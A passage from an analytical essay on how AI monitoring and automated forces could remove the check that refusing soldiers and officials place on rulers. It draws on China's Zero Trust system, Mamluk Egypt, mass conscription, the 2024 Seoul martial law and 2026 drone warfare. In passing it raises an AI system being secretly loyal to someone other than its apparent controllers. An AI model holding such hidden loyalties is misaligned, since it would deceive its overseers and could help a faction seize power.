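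Monitoring threatens civil servants' ability to resist abuses of power, which has little to do with rents. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can resist because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. A clerk, for example, can delay a file for a month and blame the backlog. AI can now combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. In response, Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect officials. If she is right, administrators like those who limited the doges of Venice would have less room to obstruct, even if the state still needed all of them.

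But according to the summary of Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing" because a regime still needs people to coerce others, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. If a whole regiment refuses to fire, the ruler can tell without AI, but he needs another regiment to carry out the order.

Monitoring systems also make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a dilemma in setting the threshold for flagging people. A low threshold leads to innocent people being punished and a backlash, while a high one misses real threats, and China has swung between tightening and abruptly loosening control. Suppose that 50 of a ruler's 10,000 soldiers are planning a coup, and that a system catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 2 percent of loyal soldiers. It flags 45 plotters and 199 loyal soldiers, so more than four in five of the people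 flagged are innocent. If the ruler punishes them all, the other soldiers have less reason to stay loyal, but investigating each case requires investigators he can trust.

### The officials who switched off Zero Trust

China has used AI to monitor its own officials since at least the 2010s, and some of them resisted. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed one such system with the Communist Party's internal control bodies, and the researchers called it Zero Trust. The system had helped catch 8,721 officials although it covered only 30 counties and cities, according to Chen's early 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*.

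The system could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. If his savings jumped, or a family member bid for a public contract, it estimated the probability that he was corrupt and alerted the authorities if that passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether money for a village road had been spent on building one.

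The 30 places made up about 1 percent of the country's administrative area and were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher told Chen that the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. Most of the people caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county switched the system off, and a party official in Ningxiang, which still used it, spoke of "enormous pressure".

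The evidence that officials shut the system down to protect themselves comes mainly from unnamed researchers on the project, and none of the local governments answered Chen's questions. There were also other reasons to object to the system, since no law authorised a computer to search those databases and it was bad at explaining its conclusions. By Chen's figures, Zero Trust accounted for well under 1 percent of the more than 1.4 million people disciplined in the anti-corruption campaign since 2012.

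Still, the case shows how much monitoring can depend on the people it monitors. Local officials had to hand over the data, and did so reluctantly. Disciplinary staff spent many hours labelling past cases to train the system, and people made every final decision. A county government could end the monitoring by disconnecting the system.

Central authorities have since taken up the idea. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that China's top anti-corruption bodies are using AI to find irregularities and speed up cases. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines for public tenders, which followed Xi Jinping's call in January 2025 for better tools. That same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained a state assets administrator after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken hundreds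 of thousands of yuan in bribes. The officials who switched off Zero Trust therefore only delayed monitoring.

This kind of monitoring can help ordinary owners. One researcher said Zero Trust was particularly useful for detecting suspicious property transfers, land acquisitions and house demolitions. When a county chief wants to sell a villager's land to a developer, the villager is safer if Beijing can see the sale. But if Beijing itself wants the land, the monitoring doesn't protect him, and an official who might once have stalled on his behalf now has to explain the delay.

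Soldiers have better means of resisting than county clerks, and some have more to lose. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an army that expects to be disbanded attempts a coup when the government can't compensate it. Soldiers who see their replacements arriving are in a similar position. So are the allies Forethought describes, whom a leader could discard after a coup, since they can foresee this before they agree to help. A faction that openly set a date for replacing its army would give the army a reason to act first.

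A state might not need to set a date for replacing its soldiers. In Forethought's military scenario, the state adopts robots because of a foreign rival, and soldiers may welcome machines that take over the most dangerous work. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect competition between states to drive automation without anyone planning a seizure of power. The state might then replace soldiers one unit at a time, with no obvious moment for those remaining to act.

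### Loyalty pay with fewer people

Multiplying the earlier formula for loyalty pay by the number of armed agents, N, gives the ruler's total bill, as long as the result is positive:

total = pR/q − N(1 − p)c

As before, R is revenue, q the fraction of agents a plot needs, p its chance of success and c the punishment for failure.

The first term doesn't contain N because two effects cancel out. In a smaller force, each plotter expects a larger share of the same prize and so costs more to keep loyal, but there are fewer soldiers to pay. The size of the force affects only the second term, the saving from the fear of punishment. With 10,000 soldiers, the loyalty bill is 400 − 160 = 240. If machines replace all but 100 of them and nothing else changes, the bill rises by about two-thirds, to 400 − 1.6, or about 398.

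| Change | People | Chance that a plot succeeds | Pay per person | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 20% | 0.024 | 240 | 24% |
| Monitoring alone | 10,000 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fewer people | 100 | 20% | 3.98 | 398 | 39.8% |
| Fewer people, each with more control | 100 | 40% | 7.99 | 799 | 79.9% |
| Fewer people with little control | 100 | 1% | 0.18 | 18 | 1.8% |
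| The same, but any one of them can try alone (q = 0.01) | 100 | 1% | 9.98 | 998 | 99.8% |

The total rent a ruler has to pay depends mostly on whether the people who receive it could topple him, while their number determines how widely he has to spread it. A hundred operators with a one-in-five chance of taking over would receive more in total than 10,000 soldiers used to, and each operator would receive about 166 times as much as a soldier did. The total falls to 18 only if the operators' chance of success also falls, in this example to 1 percent.

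Having fewer people doesn't by itself make a plot less likely to succeed. The ruler might divide the operators' access so that half of them together still couldn't command the machines, or keep them unarmed and under guard. But if the operators control the machines, a plot by 50 of them could be more dangerous than one by 5,000 riflemen, because far fewer people would have to keep the secret. In the extreme case in the last row, a single operator who could act alone would have an expected gain of 10 even with a 1 percent chance of success, and buying off all 100 operators would take almost the whole revenue. Forethought adds that an AI system could be secretly loyal to someone other than its apparent master, so the faction might be wrong about whom its forces obey.

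Punishment can't easily close the gap. At the baseline, the ruler needs no loyalty pay if a failed plotter loses 0.05. With 100 people and the same chance of success, each would have to lose 5, a hundred times as much, and a ruler who already executes plotters can't make the punishment much harsher.

In the monitoring row, better surveillance lowers the chance of a successful plot from 20 to 9 percent, and loyalty pay disappears with all 10,000 soldiers still in place. They still need ordinary wages but no longer receive a rent for staying loyal. False alarms would bring back part of the cost. If the ruler wrongly punished one loyal soldier in five, the bill would be about 38. Monitoring could therefore end much of the rent-sharing before machines replaced any soldiers. Soldiers could still refuse to fire on a crowd, so Amegashie's separate price for getting them to do so would remain.

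By the same arithmetic, a ruler has to share p/q of whatever he confiscates from people outside the force. That is 40 of every 100 at the baseline, but only 2 with 100 operators who have a 1 percent chance. The example assumes that he can always find people to carry out the confiscation. Where his soldiers would have refused, he used to get nothing, and machines that obeyed the order would leave him with 98 of every 100.

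## Historical evidence: slave soldiers, foreign guards, mass armies and refusals to obey

No ruler has ever had a force that obeys every order. Many have sought soldiers with as few ties as possible to the people they policed, while others have needed a large share of their own subjects to fight. If property in general depends on armed people who can refuse orders, it should have been more secure where rulers had to recruit at home than where they bought or hired outsiders.

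### Sultans who bought their armies

From the ninth century, Muslim rulers built armies of mamluks, slaves bought as boys in non-Muslim lands and trained as elite soldiers. Kings in western Europe raised troops through feudal lords, who held land in return for military service.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long Christian and Muslim rulers stayed on the throne. Their reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings lasted longer and longer compared with Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how rulers recruited soldiers. A king who wanted knights had to deal with lords who had land and armed men of their own, and the lords could ask for limits on his power in return. A sultan could buy soldiers abroad, so local notables had much less to bargain with.

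A king was safer when his lords were stronger. The loyalty-pay formula suggests one reason: the throne is worth less to plotters if the next king will face the same lords and limits. Lords who can bargain also get some of what they want without a coup. Blaydes and Chaney find statistical evidence linking limits on rulers to political stability. They suggest that reliance on mamluks may explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced the king, happened in England and not in Egypt.

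A rough count for those two countries supports the same conclusion. Between 1250 and 1517, Egypt had more than forty sultans, who reigned for under seven years on average, and England had thirteen kings. But five of those kings lost the throne by force, so lords with their own armies were still a danger to the king.

The length of a reign measures how safe the ruler was, and is a much weaker measure of how safe his subjects were. Other differences could also have produced the gap in reign length. European crowns increasingly passed to the eldest son, while the Mamluk state in Egypt had no fixed rule of succession, and a clear heir probably lengthens reigns whoever supplies the army. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, also sets out rival explanations for why the Middle East later fell behind economically. Timur Kuran blames Islamic inheritance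 law and religious endowments, which he thinks kept people from accumulating capital and forming corporations. Jared Rubin argues that Islam was better than Christianity at making rulers legitimate, and Avner Greif points to a collectivist culture among Jewish traders in the region. None of these explanations depends on slave soldiers, and they could all be partly true.

### Property under the slave soldiers

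The mamluks overthrew the dynasty they served. Al-Salih, the Ayyubid sultan of Egypt, had bought a great many of them. After he died in 1249 they killed his son and heir, and in 1250 they took the throne, which they held for 267 years. *Synopsis of Events* (2022), a chapter in a history of the Mamluk Sultanate, traces the new state to a junta of slave soldiers who turned on their patron.

Sultans valued mamluks because they had no local allies, but the mamluks turned out not to need any to take power. They spoke Turkic languages, mostly married slave women from their own homelands and had little to do with the people of Cairo, so ordinary Egyptians had no patrons, relatives or neighbours among them. Automated enforcement would put everyone in nearly the same position, so the treatment of property in Mamluk Egypt bears directly on the argument.

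Most farmland belonged to the regime as a whole. In return for service, a soldier received an *iqta'*, a temporary and revocable right to the tax revenue of particular villages. A commander might hold between one and ten villages, and typically passed about two-thirds of the revenue to the men under him. The regime moved soldiers from one grant to another so that they would not form local ties. A soldier therefore had little reason to spend money on villages he would soon lose, although the state maintained the main irrigation canals. Peasants may have been able to sell or rent the right to work a plot, but they did not own the land.

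This was rent-sharing on a very large scale, and the people who received the rents had no secure property either. Only a purchased foreigner could become a mamluk, so a commander's sons could not inherit his position, and they could almost never inherit his villages. The state could seize any house or estate he bought with his savings. Although he and his colleagues were the government, his income was only a personal privilege.

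Many commanders found a way round this. According to Blaydes, a commander could return his grant to the army office, buy the same land from the treasury as private property, and get a judge to approve its conversion into a *waqf*, a religious endowment. He then named his descendants as hereditary administrators, and the deed could provide them with salaries, food and housing. Endowments were partly protected from confiscation. Religious scholars accepted the practice because their own institutions depended on such gifts, and some judges made good money from it.

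Land surveys from 1376 and 1480 show how far this went. Many villages contained several kinds of land, and the surveys don't record how much of each. For each kind, Blaydes therefore gives a lower figure, which counts only villages with no other kind, and an upper figure, which counts every village with any land of that kind. The figures below are in thousands of feddans (one feddan was about 0.64 hectares).

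| Kind of land | 1376, lower | 1376, upper | 1480, lower | 1480, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' and officials' revocable grants | 692 | 834 | 65 | 823 |
| Religious endowments | 76 | 143 | 162 | 806 |
| The sultan's own land | 249 | 284 | 25 | 94 |
| Bureau that paid the royal mamluks | 2 | 4 | 336 | 394 |
| State treasury | none recorded | none recorded | 125 | 143 |

Endowments clearly grew, since the lower figure for 1480 exceeds the upper figure for 1376. Blaydes concludes that insiders gradually took land from the state, which left too little to support the army and exposed the regime to invasion. She also finds that they had to do it piecemeal. In her statistical model, the chance that a village of revocable grants became part grant and part endowment was 16 percent for a village of 145 feddans and 84 percent for one of 8,000. People apparently took only part of a large village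 because they couldn't get away with taking all of it.

The evidence that the state lost control is weaker than the evidence that endowments spread. The upper figure for revocable grants hardly changed in a century, so much of that land may still have supported soldiers in villages that also had endowments. The area of villages held entirely by the sultan, the royal mamluks' bureau and the treasury rose from about 251,000 feddans to about 486,000. The regime seems to have taken over some of the land directly and paid more of its soldiers in wages. Historians also have other explanations for the regime's decline, including plague, neglect of farming and the loss of its monopoly on the spice trade. Blaydes answers that the worst plague came in 1347–48, almost thirty years before the earlier survey, though she acknowledges that plague returned.

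When revenue fell short, the sultans took more from people outside the regime by taxing urban trade more heavily, confiscating goods and forcing merchants to make purchases. Unpaid soldiers sometimes mutinied, and civilians often suffered as a result.

Egypt therefore supports the claim that property is less safe when the people who carry weapons have no connection to property owners. The government depended heavily on its soldiers, but this dependence did not benefit anyone else. Endowments did protect some wealth without any soldier refusing an order. Religious law protected them, and the commanders respected it partly because it also protected their own families' wealth. Anyone could in principle found an endowment, but buying farmland for one took influence at the treasury.

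### An army that saw its replacement coming

The argument also assumes that a ruler can replace his soldiers before they act against him. The Ottoman janissaries stopped one sultan from replacing them but failed to stop another. They began as slave soldiers whom the state took as boys from Christian families, but by the eighteenth century most had wives, sons and often a trade in the city. Sultan Selim III built a separate army on European lines, and in 1807 the janissaries and their allies overthrew him. Mahmud II, who came to the throne in 1808, promoted officers who would support him and won over senior clergy before announcing a new force in 1826. The janissaries rebelled again, and his artillery destroyed their barracks.

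An army may thus strike first and still lose to a more patient ruler. But Mahmud needed gunners to fire on other soldiers, and the gunners could have refused.

### Guards from abroad

Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest device for preventing coups. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, whose members came mostly from Scandinavia and later from England. In 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, founder of the security contractor Blackwater, to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. The New York Times reported that Prince wanted no Muslims in it because he did not trust them to kill other Muslims.

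Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority, and it has recruited many of its police from Sunni communities in countries such as Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. In 2011 these recruits helped put down mass protests, with support from Saudi troops and police from the United Arab Emirates. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about weapons and political systems, describes the general strategy of picking enforcers from another ethnic group, whose resentment of the local people makes brutality easier. According to the essay, autonomous weapons will make the same thing possible on a much larger scale.

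A foreign guard is less likely to spare a crowd out of fellow feeling. He may also be less dangerous to the ruler, since few local people would follow him, although the mamluks seized power without local followers. He still needs regular pay, and he can go home if it stops.

Property rights in the Gulf monarchies do not fit a simple version of the argument. Abu Dhabi has a financial zone where the courts apply English common law, which investors trust. Its rulers want foreign capital, so they have reason to protect it regardless of who guards them. But that reason comes from their dependence on investors, and a ruler could satisfy investors without giving the same protection to a family whose house stands in the way of a road.

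### Armies of millions

By contrast, the great powers put millions of their own subjects in uniform between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the Second World War. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute this change to the railway rather than to the French Revolution, which many people credit.

Across thirteen great powers as a group, neither the size of armies nor the share of the population under arms rose significantly after 1789, according to data covering 1600 to 2000. Both jumped after 1859, when France made major use of railways in its Italian campaign. Before then, armies carried their supplies by wagon or took food from the surrounding land, and an army of several million men would soon have starved. Trains could feed an army that large, and the telegraph made it possible to command. States could then mobilise up to a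 tenth of their populations, and the average wartime force was 5.7 times as large in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth.

After about 1970 armies shrank again, as guided weapons allowed states to hit targets from a distance. Onorato and colleagues find that countries with more kilometres of railway mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. They place less weight on the missile result because a state that already wanted a smaller army might have bought missiles for that reason. For railways, they have some evidence that governments expecting war did not generally build more.

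If governments extended rights because they needed mass armies, that reason began to weaken half a century ago. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither has taken the vote away from the men it no longer drafts or made their houses easier to seize. So a right can survive for decades after a government stops needing a mass army. This is only partly reassuring, because those governments still needed taxpayers and workers, and their smaller armies still consisted of people who could refuse orders.

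### What conscripts received

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription leads governments to widen the vote. Their sample covered 1,371 country-years in which some men still couldn't vote, and included 47 extensions of male suffrage to new social classes. They adjusted for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

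| Situation | Yearly chance that more men get the vote |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | about 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

If each year is independent, a four-year war fought with conscripts has about a 40 percent chance of leading to an extension, compared with 6 percent for a country without conscription. Conscription alone made no clear difference. Governments seem to have granted extensions when soldiers were risking their lives.

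Ingesson and colleagues compare two explanations for why conscription might extend the vote. Conscripts may be able to demand the vote in exchange for service, or governments may fear large numbers of men who have learned to use weapons. Fear should matter most just after a war, when the soldiers come home, and should lead to reforms beyond the vote. The data fit the exchange explanation better. Conscription had no detectable connection with transitions to democracy, even just after a war. Nor did it raise the chance that women got the vote, which fits the exchange explanation because states rarely conscripted women.

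Germany and Britain illustrate the pattern. The new German Empire, which relied on conscripts, gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, after the war with France. Britain introduced conscription only during the First World War and gave all adult men the vote only in 1918. But German voters could not dismiss the chancellor, so the wide franchise gave them limited control of the government.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, give more weight to fear of revolution. They use revolutions and unrest in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European governments would have felt between 1820 and 1938, and find that suffrage was more likely to expand when the threat was greater. They also find some evidence that war prompted reform, so both explanations may hold.

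Which machines would remove a government's reason to grant the vote depends on why people got it. If they got it in exchange for fighting, machines that can fight foreign wars would be enough, even if they were useless against a crowd at home. If they got it because rulers feared a revolt, machines matter to the extent that they can put one down. A faction might have one kind of machine well before the other.

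The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2017), which covers Athens and the Roman Republic through to the twentieth century, that elites shared power when they needed large numbers of willing soldiers against a dangerous enemy, and took it back when they no longer did. Black Americans' military service, for example, strengthened their claim to civil rights. Early modern Europe is a difficulty for this account, because it had big armies of infantry and gunpowder weapons but remained under kings for centuries. Part of Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's answer is that monarchs could still work with landed elites and recruit without offering commoners the vote. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the same difficulty, asking why democracy had not followed when longbows, pikes and guns ended the dominance of mounted knights by about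 1500. Evidently, rulers' need for many soldiers is not enough unless the soldiers can also refuse to serve until they get something in return.

In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews this literature and doubts that fear of armed citizens was the main cause of modern democracy. He thinks the need for soldiers in foreign wars, economic development and the growing value of educated workers mattered more. He therefore expects the automation of ordinary work to threaten democracy more than the automation of armies, though he thinks both would contribute to the threat.

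### Votes were not property rights

These studies measure votes, and voters may not protect property. Scheve and Stasavage, cited by Ingesson and colleagues, find that governments raised taxes on the rich steeply during and after the two world wars to compensate those who had fought. Veterans also received pensions and other benefits. A rich landowner could reasonably have said that the mass army had made his wealth less secure.

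High taxes are compatible with impersonal rights because a tax that a parliament passes for everyone above a certain income is different from a confiscation that depends on whom the ruler dislikes. The taxpayer knows the rule, can plan around it and can go to court if an official gets it wrong.

China is a harder case. Onorato and colleagues mention that soldiers of the People's Liberation Army fought in the 1940s while land reform was abolishing landlords' privileges. The Communists needed peasants to fight and attracted their support by giving them other people's land. An army that depends on the majority may defend the majority's property or help the majority take other people's. In the 1950s the Communist government collectivised the land, including the plots peasants had just received.

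Mass armies therefore give the argument only partial support. They strengthened ordinary men's bargaining position, particularly in wartime, and what these men bargained for depended on what they already had.

### Soldiers who did not carry out their orders

The power to refuse does not require a mass army. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they report that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They estimate that a nonviolent campaign was about 46 times as likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected.

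A ratio that large makes sense only as a ratio of odds. If a campaign had a one-in-three chance of success without defections, its odds would be 1 to 2, and multiplying those odds by 46 would raise its chance to about 96 percent. The estimate probably exaggerates how much defections cause success, since soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that already seems likely to fall. It still suggests that few governments survive once their own forces turn against them.

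Ingesson and colleagues find no sign that conscript armies make coups against democracies less likely, which is another reason not to rely on recruiting the right soldiers. Conscripts helped overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, although they also helped defeat a revolt by French officers against Charles de Gaulle. Ordinary soldiers find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and Ingesson and colleagues suspect that officers' attitudes matter more.

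Events in Seoul in December 2024 fit that suspicion. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned the activities of the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end martial law by majority vote. Police blocked the gates, and members climbed the fence to get in.

The army sent special forces by helicopter, and the helicopters had to cross restricted airspace. Kim Moon-sang, the colonel who controlled access, later testified that nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, so he withheld permission. This delayed the helicopters by about forty minutes. When the soldiers arrived, they broke windows and entered the building. Staff had piled furniture in the corridors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers, but the soldiers didn't fire their rifles.

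Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon denies this. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The troops dragged nobody out. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

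Most of the troops in Seoul obeyed the order to go to the Assembly, and there was no mutiny. But one colonel asked for a reason, another kept some men waiting, and the soldiers inside moved slowly. The troops were mainly career soldiers, so conscription doesn't explain their restraint. If the helicopters had landed forty minutes earlier, the soldiers might have occupied the chamber before the 151 members needed for the vote reached it.

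An automated force could remove all these delays. An air-traffic system programmed to treat the president's authority as sufficient would have cleared the flight at once. It could also have been programmed to require a lawful reason for every flight, as Kim did for this one. The outcome would depend on who had written the system's rules and who could change them that night.

### Forces that obeyed

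In Iran, just over a year later, the security forces obeyed their rulers, and no major unit changed sides. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026, security forces fired on crowds in many cities. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups estimated many more.

The Revolutionary Guards, who have large business interests, and the Basij militia under their command took a leading part. Amegashie's condition for soldiers to fight helps explain why they obeyed. Their commanders would lose their incomes, and possibly their lives, if the government fell, so they had good reason to defend it even at great risk. Rent-sharing in this case seems to have made the forces willing to shoot people in the street.

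The soldiers in Seoul had much less to lose by holding back than Iran's security forces did. They faced an elected parliament on live television in a country whose courts had jailed former presidents, and Yoon had given most of them no warning. Iran's rulers had spent decades choosing and rewarding the people who would have to shoot. Security forces in both countries can refuse orders, but a ruler with enough time can find people who are unlikely to refuse.

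Neither crisis was about property. The Soviet collectivisation of farming is a better test of a large seizure, because the Red Army consisted mostly of peasants and their families were losing their land. Stalin relied mainly on the political police, local officials and party activists, including some 25,000 urban factory workers. Widespread peasant revolts and worries about the army's mood contributed to a retreat in March 1930, and millions of households left the collective farms. The campaign soon resumed, and by the end of the decade almost all peasants were in collectives.

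A government can therefore seize property even if its army is full of the owners' sons, as long as it has enough other people to do the work. Soldiers' reluctance may have delayed the seizure, but it didn't prevent it. This counts against the premise that refusal keeps property safe, at least in a dictatorship that has already built a separate force for such work. Determined governments have already seized property without automated enforcement, which would make it easier.

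### Soldiers without families

The anthropologist Ernest Gellner used "gelding" to mean the old practice of choosing servants who could not found dynasties. Some rulers employed eunuchs, the Catholic Church required its priests to be celibate, and Blaydes places the mamluks in the same tradition because their sons could not succeed them. A machine goes further, since it has no relatives to favour and needs no wages.

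The mamluk coup of 1250 is a poor guide to what machines would do. The mamluks wanted power and wealth for familiar human reasons. Whether an AI system might act against its controllers depends on its training and design, and the coup provides no evidence about either. Cases of unpaid soldiers who mutinied and officers who changed sides to save their careers also concern human behavior, so they apply to automated forces only to the extent that people command and maintain those forces.

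The evidence about the rest of the population is more useful. Egyptian notables had little bargaining power because the sultan did not need them to fight, and the same would have been true if his soldiers had been machines. For the same reason, the effect of wartime conscription on voting rights should disappear when a state can fight without conscripts, whatever it uses in their place.

The statistics on defections can't settle what would happen if there were no one to defect, since protesters also strike, refuse to pay taxes and stop cooperating with officials. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel nearly everyone nearby. Another replies that a ruler whose robots can hold the mines and build more robots no longer needs people to accept his government.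 They disagree mainly about how much the ruler still wants from the population and how many people he is willing to kill or expel.

In Mamluk Egypt, a small foreign elite collected most of the country's agricultural revenue for more than two centuries from villages where its members did not live, without killing or expelling the peasants. Religious scholars supported it, and it would probably have faced rebellions if its soldiers had lived scattered across the countryside. Still, a hostile or indifferent population seems easier to tax than the commenter supposes. But the mamluks needed the peasants alive and working, and a faction with automated farms and factories might not.

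The demand for secure property in Egypt came largely from the soldiers. Commanders turned revocable grants into endowments because they had nothing else they could leave to their children, and this also benefited scholars, schools and mosques. Machines would not demand secure property. The members of a controlling faction would have children too, but they could protect their families' wealth by private agreement and might not need a judge, a religious endowment or any rule that other people could use.

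## How much enforcement machines can do in 2026

A faction that wanted to do without soldiers would need machines for every part of their work. To take a farm from a family, a government has to see what is happening there, identify the owner, decide to act, remove the people, keep them from coming back and get a harvest from the land. In late 2026, machines do much of the seeing and identifying. They can also seize and hold things, but almost always with human operators. But many kinds of property exist only as database entries, and a government can take those without removing anybody.

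### Seeing, identifying and deciding

Surveillance used to depend on how many people a government could pay to listen to calls and read letters. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) describes security forces that use AI to go through messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than staff could, at prices that poorer governments can increasingly afford. The political scientist Molly Roberts, talking with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, suggests that AI may let governments rely less on human agents for surveillance.

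Identifying someone is easiest when the state already has her photograph and a reason to look for her. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, machines are far less reliable at picking out dangerous people among millions whom nobody suspects yet.

Machines have made identifying targets in war much faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives figures for Maven, the American military's targeting system. Its users could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Anthropic's language model Claude had streamlined their work. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Maven could apparently supply targets many times faster than American forces were striking them.

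Approving targets requires authority more than labour. If one officer approved 5,000 targets in an eight-hour day, he would have less than six seconds for each. Fifty officers sharing the work would have almost five minutes for each target, and some of them might object. The same software could be used in both cases, so the number of people able to refuse depends on how the commander assigns the approvals.

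### Seizing a person or a thing

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft, often loaded with explosives, that a pilot steers through its camera. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 of them in June 2026 and Ukraine about 50 percent more. It puts Russian casualties that month at about 39,300 and attributes up to 90 percent of Russian casualties to these drones. On those figures, Ukraine launched at least a dozen drones for every Russian they killed or wounded, though many would have been aimed at vehicles and positions.

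Flying drones takes a lot of people. Steckler finds that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says that between January and June, Ukraine recruited 12,500 more people into its drone units than Russia did.

AI helps mainly with the last stretch of the flight. The pilot still picks the target, but software can keep the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a pilot can reach around five times as many targets. One Ukrainian company supplies guidance modules for $300.

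A drone can blow up a lorry, but enforcement at home usually means seizing people or property through arrest, eviction or repossession, and machines do very little of this. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, but officers fly them and make any arrests. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes American police use of robot dogs and patrol robots as still at an early stage. New York's police tried out a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, accompanied by an officer, and withdrew it after a few months.

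Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories, where a robot can repeat the same task all day. An eviction is less predictable, partly because the occupants may barricade the door. If an eviction took twenty steps and a robot succeeded at each one 96 percent of the time, it would complete all twenty without a mistake less than half the time. It could try again after most mistakes, but it couldn't undo one that broke someone's arm.

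### Holding ground

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were supply runs, because Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and attack. The figures come from a system in which units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so units have a strong incentive to log their missions. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of people to run the robots.

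Some of these robots now attack without soldiers beside them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports an assault that Russian drones defeated. The robots carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosives for suicide attacks, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe thinks the next 28 might get through, since Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. But if each robot needed its own pilot, at least 28 people took part remotely. The robots would also have needed batteries and ammunition delivered under fire to hold a captured trench.

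Russia has lost many ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports more than 500 destroyed or disabled in August. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the year's total above 4,000 by late November, although the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count gives only 3,213 since 2022. Both totals are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses. Ukraine says the losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. A faction that had dismissed its soldiers could not fall back on them.

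### Keeping seized assets productive

The number of people a faction needs after seizing an asset varies greatly with the asset. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks at iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, and controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, oversee them. Mechanics still have to work on site, but a faction that seized such a mine would need far fewer willing people than a traditional mine employs. A design firm could lose most of its value in a week if its engineers resigned, unless AI could take over their work. If the faction took only the firm's shares, the engineers might keep working as before, since they would still be paid.

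### Taking property by changing a record

Most people who own listed shares have no certificate. A broker's database shows that Maria, a hypothetical investor, owns 2,000 shares. A central depository's database shows the total the broker holds for all its customers, and the company's own register may list only a nominee. A government that wants Maria's shares can put her name on a confiscation list and order brokers to apply it, without having to find her.

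| Step | People who must act now | If AI agents do the office work |
|---|---|---|
| A minister signs the order | 1 | 1 |
| An official enters Maria's name on the list | 1 | 0 |
| The broker's software finds her account, and an analyst confirms the match | 1 | 0 |
| The broker's staff enter and approve a transfer to the state | 2 | 0 |
| The depository's software settles the transfer | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

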